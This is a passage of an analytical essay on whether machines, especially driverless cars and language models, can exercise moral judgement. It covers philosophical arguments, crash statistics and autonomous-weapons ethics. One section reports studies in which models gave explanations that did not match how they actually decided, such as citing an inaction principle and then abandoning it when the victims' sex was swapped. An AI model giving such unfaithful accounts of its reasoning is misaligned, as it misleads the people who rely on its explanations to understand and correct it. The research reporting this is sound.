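The philosopher John Danaher sets out the objection in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). It holds that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified, and that because it cannot be, no machine can exercise it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a definition under which codifying morality would require universal rules that "the morally uneducated person could competently apply in any situation". A person could apply such rules without any moral sense, by checking whether each rule's conditions hold, roughly as a computer does when it runs a program.

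John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could write a set of rules that captures moral judgement. However subtle the rules, he thought, there would always be cases where following them mechanically seemed wrong. For example, the rule "never enter an occupied lane" would needlessly keep a car out of a lane whose only occupant is a cyclist 80 metres away. An engineer can add an exception for distant cyclists, but that exception then needs its own exception for fast ones. McDowell thought that a person who sees when to stop applying a rule is relying on something other than rules.

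Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgement depends on general principles, a view known as particularism. A fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, a pedestrian waving a car on usually gives the driver a reason to go, but if the pedestrian is a small child pretending to be a police officer, the same wave is a reason to wait.

W. D. Ross accepted general duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring people, but he thought they often conflict. When they do, he thought, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which duty matters most. The taxi company owes its passenger a safe ride and owes the pedestrian and the cyclist protection from injury. A planner settles such conflicts with fixed weights, and Ross did not believe any formula could do this.

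Even philosophers who put rules at the centre of morality usually accept that applying them takes judgement. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that every rule needs interpreting, and that no final rule can guarantee the right interpretation. For example, "take care near schools" does not specify how much care to take on a Sunday, and a rule about Sundays would also need interpreting if the school held a fair that day.

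One reply is that a car does not need to handle every moral question. Anderson and Anderson propose deriving explicit principles from cases on which ethicists agree. They expect agreement in many of the areas where people will use autonomous machines, because it is easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible for most driving, but less so for the choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist, where minimising total risk and protecting the worst-off person can require different paths and both principles have thoughtful defenders.

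### Are machines limited to rules?

For the claim about machines, Purves and colleagues rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer needs a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could reproduce people's tacit knowledge. They leave open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts until they fit together, but they think a programmed machine could have none of these.

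Danaher replies that they overlook machine learning. A programmer can give a system thousands of sample cases and a procedure for finding patterns in them, without writing down any moral principle. This reply works against the simple form of the argument, which uses "rule" in two senses. A neural network's program fixes every step of its arithmetic, but none of those steps is a moral rule. Even if nobody can state morality in principles that people could apply mechanically, a very large calculation might still reach the same verdicts as a wise person. If no calculation could do this, and if brains turned out to work by computation, people could not exercise moral judgement either.

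A learning system that escapes this argument is not necessarily a good judge. A network can learn a pattern that fits every training example but fails in other cases. If every pedestrian in its training cases was standing, it might learn to protect upright shapes and neglect a person who has fallen. Someone teaching a child by example can count on the child sharing a sense of what matters, and can ask the child to explain. Engineers cannot tell from a network's millions of internal values whether it learned "do not endanger cyclists" or something that only resembled it in training.

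Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that even a perfect imitation of human moral verdicts would not amount to moral judgement. For Sparks, a moral judge can step back from any aim and ask whether pursuing it would be right. A system that predicts people's moral verdicts does not assess whether those verdicts are right, so it could preserve the prejudices of a particular time and place. A system trained to maximise a reward likewise cannot assess whether pursuing that reward is right. Sparks does not rule out a machine that could make such assessments, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

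Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that building a machine to exercise moral judgement would create problems of its own. If the machine is not conscious, it will probably lack capacities, such as empathy, that people rely on in moral decisions. If its mind is rich enough to overcome this, it may have moral standing, and making it obey us may wrong it. Either way, they conclude, programming it to make moral decisions reliably will be very hard.

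The problem with a conscious machine seems to be as much how people may treat it as how well it would judge. But *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* also gives a reason to doubt its reliability. A machine that interpreted rules in the light of its own values would be expressing a character, and nobody could guarantee in advance that this character would be good, just as nobody can for a human driver.

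Experiments can partly address the worry about machines without consciousness. Even if language models lack consciousness, researchers can give them moral cases and compare their answers with people's.

### What a language model does with a moral case

A language model splits the text of a case into short pieces and represents each as a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then adjust each list based on the others, so that "child" affects how the model processes "swerve". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of writing, then train it further on good answers and on people's ratings. So-called reasoning models also write long intermediate text before they answer.

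Suppose a car's brakes fail, and it will kill four people if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. A program with written rules would count the people in each group and apply an instruction such as "spare the larger group", and an engineer could point to the line of code that produced the decision. A language model has no such line, because its answer depends on patterns learned from training data that includes philosophy books, crash reports and online arguments. These patterns let it respond to facts that nobody listed in advance, such as a cyclist's shout that she is carrying a baby, but they may also make it respond to things that should make no difference, such as the order of the options. Even if developers give it written principles, it has to use the same learned patterns to interpret them.

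Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that this is enough for a kind of Kantian alignment without moral agency. In Kant's ethics, people test the maxim, or principle, behind an action by asking whether everyone could act on it. Forming a suitable maxim takes judgement about which facts matter. According to KU News' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), Sanwoolu accepts that AI lacks this practical judgement but regards the transformer, the network design behind most language models, as a functional equivalent that can take account of morally important facts. How good an equivalent it is depends on which facts change a model's answers.

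### How language models answer driverless-car dilemmas

Most of these tests adapt dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare. The largest, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), compared 75 model versions from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families. Each standard model judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each reasoning model judged 5,000 because reasoning models took longer. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

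Takemoto measured how much each factor changed the chance that a model would spare a group. If a model spared a group 70 per cent of the time when its members were young and 30 per cent when they were elderly, with everything else balanced, the effect of age would be 0.4. The nine effects form a profile, and Takemoto calculated the distance between each model's profile and the average profile of the survey's human respondents.

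Larger models were closer to the human average. A tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21 per cent, so on this trend a model would need to be roughly a thousand times larger to halve it. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Reasoning models were also closer to the human average, especially among smaller models.

A model can be close to the average respondent without judging well. If respondents favoured executives over homeless people, a model that did the same would score higher, although many ethics committees want cars to ignore such traits. The respondents came mostly from Western countries. Takemoto relied on published estimates for the size of the GPT and Claude models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 or 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation than today's.

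Developers can also change a model's answers with little training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version learned to pursue its own interest, and the other learned to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In driverless-car dilemmas, both favoured saving more lives. When asked about buying a car programmed to do this, only the self-interested version became less willing if family members would be at risk. Neither version had been trained on cases about cars. A model's apparent judgement about family may therefore reflect a choice its developers made, perhaps without considering families or cars.

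### Do the models' reasons explain their choices?

A judge normally gives reasons, and language models readily do the same. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 640 driverless-car dilemmas to models from families including GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They asked for the reasoning before the decision in one condition and after it in the other. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half of the types were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved. The other half were deontological, appealing to duties or principles such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

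On a scale from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all outcomes), models averaged 0.05 when they reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they explained their decisions afterwards. The earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced on average, though Samway and colleagues describe it as tending towards duties. The evidence is stronger for the shift towards outcomes after the decision.

Whether the models reasoned before or after deciding also changed their decisions. In dilemmas with groups of unequal size, models that reasoned first saved 79 per cent of the extra lives they could have saved, against 64 per cent for those that decided first. The researchers suggest that a model answering at once relies more on associations from its training, such as between a person's occupation and their worth, and then justifies the result. An explanation written after the choice is therefore weak evidence of how the model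 made it, though people also rationalise snap decisions.

Every model's reasoning appealed more to duties when the groups were equal in size and more to outcomes when they were not, and the contrast was greater in more capable models. Ross would probably have expected this from a sensible person, since counting lives cannot settle a choice between one life and one life, though one could call it inconsistent. The sorting of reasons into duties and outcomes was imperfect, but it agreed fairly well with human labels in a sample the researchers checked.

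A stricter test is whether a model's explanation helps predict its answer to a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, of which 1,000 were Moral Machine dilemmas and the rest were tasks such as diagnosing disease or predicting income. Given a model's answer to the first case in a pair, five other models predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation and once without.

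The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 85 per cent with one, the gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent. Across subjects, the models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so their explanations contained information. The average gain was lowest on the Moral Machine dilemmas, at 6 per cent, and highest on a diabetes dataset, at 43 per cent.

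In one dilemma, staying in the lane would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed in the lane and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so its stated principle does not explain why the men died in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma. Each model answered each case only once, so chance may have played a part.

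McDowell's view allows a more charitable interpretation of the low average. If no principle can fully capture good moral judgement, then a wise person's explanations would also be a poor guide to their next verdict. But this does not excuse the swapped case, because a wise person who cited a principle about inaction and then abandoned it because the victims were women would have given the wrong reason the first time.

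### Teaching a machine moral reasons

A language model that answers questions about cars does not control one, but other researchers have tried to put something like moral judgement into the system that acts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, adds a reasoning unit to an agent that learns by trial and error.

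The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. It might bump people off the bridge, and people who fall into the water drown unless it rescues them. The reasoning unit stores rules that hold unless something more important overrides them. Under these rules, the agent has a duty to rescue a person in the water and a duty not to push a person on the bridge into the water. If it cannot fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which one it follows. A separate component handles each duty, such as one trained to carry out rescues.

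The agent learns these rules from feedback. If it carries on with its delivery while somebody drowns, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the missing rule. It can learn priorities in the same way. In Dargasz's tests, a prototype learned its duties this way and acted on them. An engineer could also inspect the rules it had learned, which is an advantage over a network that was only rewarded for good behaviour.

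The prototype cannot refute the claim that morality resists codifying, because its moral judge was a rule-based program. The agent recovered rules that somebody had already written. Human judges could supply subtler feedback, but the agent would still store what it learned as rules and priorities, and Dancy would object that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

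Dargasz's own example shows that a priority can conceal a disputed moral judgement. An agent that ranks rescue first may push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, which Dargasz considers arguably justified. Foot, who generally ranked the duty not to injure above the duty to help, would probably have disagreed. The thesis also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities. On the city street, the pedestrian and the cyclist are both at risk, so the agent would need to know how likely each collision was before its reasons could help it choose.

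### Training on human ratings

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that learns from people's preferences, without written reasons. It is meant to take over from a car's ordinary software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The network receives 40 numbers describing the situation, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians are in each direction, and chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and set aside 40 for testing.

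Two college students with no training in ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A second network learned to predict their choices by scoring each action. Equal scores meant a 50 per cent chance that the students would prefer each action, and a one-point lead meant about a 73 per cent chance that they would prefer the higher-scoring one. The decision network was then trained mainly to choose actions with high scores.

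Mbrice and colleagues checked the network's choices against a utilitarian standard, under which the right action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. When the network trained with the students' ratings, it matched the standard in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When it trained instead directly on a reward the researchers had designed, it peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that the students rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

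The results give only weak support for this. Swerving left was correct in half of all the scenarios, so a network that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent. The trained network never swerved left, but it did swerve right. A dislike of swerving should have affected both directions, so a flaw in the training seems at least as likely to explain the result as the students' morals. The two headline figures may not be comparable, because 90.3 per cent of 40 test scenarios is not a whole number. Two raters are also too few to distinguish a general human tendency from a personal quirk.

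The researchers also trained a "Kantian" version, for which the right answer was always to stay on course. It learned this reliably, but a program that ignored its input could give the same answer, and the researchers treat the result only as a check that the training worked. A rule of always staying on course would be a poor account of Kant, and Thomson's example of a motorist who lets go of the wheel shows why staying on course is not automatically innocent.

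The study shows that a network can learn a simple moral standard when its designers supply one. Researchers chose to count casualties, just as researchers chose the weights in the Munich planner.

### From written cases to the road

Danaher explains that Purves and colleagues distinguish three ways a machine can go wrong. It can miss a relevant fact, judge the facts badly, or carry out a sound decision in the wrong way, for example too late. A written dilemma tests only judgement. The text states how many people are in each group, what they are like and who will die. On the road, software has to work these things out, and Uber's never reached a stable classification of Elaine Herzberg. Even a model with excellent moral judgement would not have helped her if it had received the same changing labels.

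The language-model studies also set no driving deadline, and none let a model steer. If a model reasoned for two seconds, the car on the city street would travel 28 metres before it decided, and the pedestrian is only 12 metres away. Samway and colleagues found that models saved fewer lives when they answered before reasoning, which is closer to what an emergency would demand.

The systems designed to act come a little closer to moral judgement, but Dargasz's agent has only crossed bridges in simulation. The Ethical Decision Head is small enough to run almost instantly, but it has not controlled a car, even in simulation, and its designers removed braking from its options. The Munich planner and its successors have handled simulated traffic with moving cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but they apply formulas that people wrote. Nobody has published evidence of a car on a public road exercising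 anything like moral judgement in an emergency.

Human drivers hardly exercise moral judgement just before a crash either, because they mostly react by reflex. They exercise it earlier, for instance when they slow down beside a line of cars outside a school. Companies have months to decide how their cars should approach such places. In that time, a language model could help by looking for situations that a draft policy handles badly, with people deciding what to change. Choosing a military target is often different, because a commander may have minutes or hours to study a vehicle and the people around it. Handing that choice to a weapon can therefore remove a judgement that a person would have made.

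## Would fewer deaths be reason enough to let machines decide?

Software without moral judgement might still kill fewer people than human drivers do, and many supporters of driverless cars think that is reason enough to use it. Human driving kills more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), a statement from the association of state highway safety offices. If driverless cars kill fewer people per mile, replacing human drivers with them would save lives, so anyone who wants humans to keep making these decisions needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the extra deaths.

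The argument is about driving as a whole, but it also covers the choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist. Nobody can approve each swerve of a driverless car, so people who let the car drive also let it decide in the rare moments when every path endangers someone.

The argument from fewer deaths starts from a well-supported premise. Chen and colleagues put the US road death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, with no lasting improvement despite better-engineered cars. The argument also depends on driverless cars being safer and on their trips replacing human driving rather than bus rides or walks.

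### Should people still be allowed to drive?

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) think it is unethical to sell driverless cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. But they think driving by hand should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk than human drivers to third parties, such as pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Sparrow and Howard reason that people may arguably risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it. The public accepts the risk of ordinary driving because people need to get around, but supports drink-driving laws because a drunk driver adds danger that transport does not require. If a car could drive itself more safely, a sober person who took the wheel would also add unnecessary danger, and would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard expect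 lawsuits against such drivers to push the law in this direction. They think governments are more likely to begin by requiring new cars to have no manual option, since people keep cars for about a decade.

The comparison with drunk drivers is weaker for careful drivers. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose 100 people drive equal distances. Ninety cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and the other ten cause 6.4, which gives an average of 1.09. A driverless fleet that caused 0.8 would lower the death rate if it replaced everyone. But replacing only the ten reckless drivers with driverless cars would lower the rate further, to 0.53, and would not expose anyone to a worse driver than before.

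Sparrow and Howard reply that governments should generally look at the total when they make public health policy, though they accept that a Kantian might want to wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even the best. They also expect engineers to reach that level quickly. A fleet with a death rate 90 per cent below average would easily be safer than the careful drivers in this example. So the case for banning human driving depends on how much safer the machines are.

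### The safety record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash count with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

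| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges allow only for chance and are calculated as if the human figures were exact. The reductions have stayed fairly stable as the fleet has grown. In a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

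The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate about 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (95 per cent range: 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

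This study provides much weaker evidence about people outside cars, because only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians, with a range of 0.03 to 1.69, and 1.19 times for cyclists, with a range of 0.38 to 3.69. With ranges this wide, Waymo could be much safer than human drivers for either group, or more dangerous. Waymo's newer figures rest on more crashes and clearly indicate an improvement, but no independent study has yet confirmed them at that scale.

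Reports of individual crashes also suggest that the cars are rarely at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo seemed to have made a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which is a limitation.

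Little of this applies to other companies. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, according to Understanding AI. The Chinese operator Apollo Go announced 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but China's government does not publish crash data. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. The evidence supports the claim that one company's cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets in a few cities without much snow, but not yet the same claim about driverless cars in general.

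### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records in the counties where its cars operate. They leave out freeways and divide the number of vehicles in each kind of crash by the miles people drove. They count vehicles rather than collisions because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two drivers. Counting collisions would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

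The researchers then divide the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of such crashes are never reported. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent rather than 82. The researchers also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets.

These choices seem to matter most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, got 1.27. Waymo's current rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only 47 per cent below theirs. The lower benchmark is probably unfair to Waymo, since it covers many quieter streets and leaves out minor injuries that only a company would report. Still, the gap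 between the two is far larger than the ranges in the table, which do not account for errors in the benchmark.

Both benchmarks include people who were drunk, distracted or speeding. They are the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the cars prevent today, but they do not show whether the cars drive better than a careful, sober person. Waymo has a computer model of an attentive driver for use in simulations, but the company cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

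Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 per cent of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. The figure rose to 44 per cent for driverless cars with people on board, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82 per cent. This is a good answer, and empty seats cannot explain why the cars injure fewer pedestrians.

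Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police records likewise count a human driver's vehicle only if something touches it, but cars that tend to stop in unexpected places may cause more crashes of this kind than people do.

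Critics can also compare Waymo's cars with a different group of drivers. Impact NYC claimed in a report that the cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a higher rate of crashes causing serious injury or death. Miller (2026) says the finding is wrong. Comparing a taxi service with professional drivers would be sensible, but Waymo maintains that no public data allow a reliable comparison across a wide range of crashes.

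### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable one. The blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers* points to a 2016 paper, *Driving to Safety*, on how many miles such a comparison would take. Suppose a fleet were exactly as deadly as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be:

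e^(−0.0000000109 × *m*)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when the exponent reaches about −3. The fleet therefore has to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than four million miles short of that distance, and at its recent pace it would have got there in July. But people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a line of cars that included a Waymo stopped at a red light, killing one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025 in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. The death in Dallas in August 2026, which CBS News reported, came after the period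 that Waymo's latest figures cover. A fleet with two deaths would have to drive about 580 million miles to pass the same test, and one with three deaths about 710 million.

In the San Francisco and Tempe crashes, the Waymo does not seem to have caused the death. Dropping them from the count would be unfair, though, because the human figures also include deaths that involved blameless drivers. A fairer test uses the rate at which human-driven cars are involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, they were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026, but the two described above are the only ones known. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical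 significance.

A fleet could fail the test and still be safer than human drivers. A fleet half as deadly as they are would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's mileage also comes from many versions of its software, so the latest version has driven only part of it. For now, the best evidence that the cars save lives is indirect. They are in far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and such crashes usually have much in common with fatal ones.

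### Do people expect too much of machines?

In July 2026 several writers argued that the public holds driverless cars to an unreasonable standard. Jonathan Adkins, the chief executive of GHSA, said that people had expected the cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record, and that the standard should be "progress, not perfection". Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, notes that Waymo cars made the news when they stalled at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, though nobody got hurt. On an average day, he adds, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers. He blames the double standard partly on people thinking they drive better than average, which leads them to compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves.

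Slotkin is right that news coverage is a poor guide to danger, but in his comparison he ignores how little the machines drive. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times as far as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver. At the human death rate, those cars would have caused about three deaths in total, so a day without one is no evidence of safety. Supporters sometimes overstate the record too. O'Malley (2026) writes in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...* that with driverless services "nobody is dying or getting hurt", but Waymo's own figures contradict this.

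Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human drivers set too low a bar. It cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, so a robotaxi that replaced a bus could make a trip more dangerous even if it drove more safely than every human driver. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) likewise argued in January that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The IIHS study has since answered some of his doubts about Waymo's safety, but it does not address whether other measures would work better. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe".

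Another objection compares road testing with drug trials. As *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents it, a company testing a cancer drug cannot avoid regulation by arguing that patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is strongest for a company with little evidence, like Uber in 2018. It is weaker for a fleet with a long record of fewer injuries, though even an approved drug needs monitoring.

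The two sides disagree less than it seems from their headlines. A regulator can let a company's cars on the road because they are safer than human drivers, and still require it to fix the way they stop on freeways or pass school buses. Withholding permission until the cars are perfect would probably lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But haste is also risky. According to Teoh and colleagues, two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

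### What a lower death toll leaves open

Even if fewer people die overall, more people in some groups may die. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars would kill 20 and 40. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but a third more pedestrians would die, many of whom might never ride in a driverless car. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, since injuries to pedestrians have fallen even more than injuries in general. But another company's cars might do worse, and we couldn't tell from the total number of deaths alone.

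Fleet statistics are also of almost no help in deciding what a car should do when it cannot protect everyone. A planner that minimises total risk and one that protects the worst-off person would behave identically on nearly all trips. Switching from one to the other might affect a handful of serious crashes, too few to show up in a record that contains only three. Two fleets could therefore have equally good records but treat the same cyclist very differently.

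Someone who supports driverless cars only because they save lives has a reason to want planners that minimise deaths. Sparrow and Howard's argument suggests instead that, if people may accept risks for themselves but not impose them on others, a planner should perhaps give more weight to the cyclist than to the passenger who chose the ride. Both views support letting machines drive, so the case for doing so does not settle which planner to use.

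Some of the people killed after a switch to driverless cars would have lived without it. If the switch cut US road deaths by 90 per cent, about 3,600 people a year would still die, some of them because of mistakes that a human driver would not have made, such as driving off with a person trapped underneath. Their families could truthfully be told that more than 32,000 other people had survived, but that would not show that the car had treated the victim acceptably.

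Most safety measures have this feature. Airbags have killed some people who would otherwise have survived, and hardly anyone thinks this makes airbags wrong. A common defence is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so everyone has reason to accept a measure that lowers their own risk. This defence works only if the measure lowers each person's risk, and it may not do so for a careful driver who switches to a mediocre driverless car, or for a pedestrian in the imaginary city. The defence also depends on death by machine being no worse than an equally likely death by human error.

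## Is it wrong for a machine to choose who dies even if it chooses well?

Many people feel that being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a person, and several philosophers have tried to explain why without relying on the machine's mistakes. They wrote mostly about autonomous weapons, but many of their arguments also apply to driverless cars. To test these arguments, suppose that the car on the city street chooses as well as a thoughtful person would. If it is still wrong to let the car choose, better software will not solve the problem.

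### Killing without moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who doubt that moral judgement can be codified, also object that a machine does not kill for reasons. They start from just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight, which requires a state to have a just cause for war, such as self-defence, and to fight because of that cause. A government that repels an invasion only as a pretext for seizing its neighbour's oil fails the second requirement. They extend this requirement to each decision to kill during the war. They argue that a machine cannot meet it, because acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that something counts in favour of the act, and machines have none.

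*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) recounts the main example used by Purves and colleagues, a soldier who is indifferent to morality. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never treats the harm an act would do as a reason against it. He joins an army fighting a just defensive war, perhaps because he loves following orders. He obeys the rules that protect civilians and kills scores of enemy soldiers. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone troubled by sending him into battle should be just as troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They accept that any army will recruit a few such people by accident, but deploying large numbers of them would be a deliberate policy, as would deploying autonomous weapons.

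They consider this a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh. For example, they imagine a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. But they accept that it would also be a moral improvement, since it would spare civilians, and that people would have to weigh this benefit against the objection. This concession is sensible, but it makes the objection hard to apply, because they do not explain how many lives a weapon would have to save to outweigh it.

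The best reply is that the people who send the machine can supply the right reasons. Dombrovszki argues that military commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do under orders, so it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intention. A conscript who thinks only about his next meal while firing at an invader still takes part in a justified defence. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons, and concludes that this question gives no grounds for preferring human troops, even ideal ones.

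The example of the soldier may also mislead. People expect someone unmoved by suffering to do something terrible once his orders run out. The example rules this out, but readers may still feel uneasy. For a cleaner test, suppose one surgeon cares deeply about her patients and loses five in a hundred, while another feels nothing for them and loses one. Most patients would choose the second. If both had the same record, most would probably prefer the one who cared. This suggests that moral reasons matter somewhat, but much less than survival.

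Purves and colleagues saw that their argument might also rule out driverless cars, which many people welcome. According to Dombrovszki, they treat cars differently because people build them for a peaceful purpose and because a car rarely makes lethal decisions, while a weapon does so routinely. Dombrovszki rejects both reasons. He argues that weapons can also serve a good purpose, since in a just war they protect innocent people and may bring peace sooner. He also thinks that only accidental killings of civilians should count in the comparison, because combatants are legitimate targets. The difference in frequency then looks much smaller.

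Dombrovszki's point about frequency seems mistaken. The indifferent soldier kills only legitimate targets, and Purves and colleagues still object to sending him, so on their view the objection applies to every lethal decision. Even if frequency mattered, the rarity of such decisions would do little to exempt cars from the objection, because a company makes its choice for a whole fleet. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, give an example in which each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of ever facing a certain kind of collision. If the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them faces it is about 0.0045 per cent.

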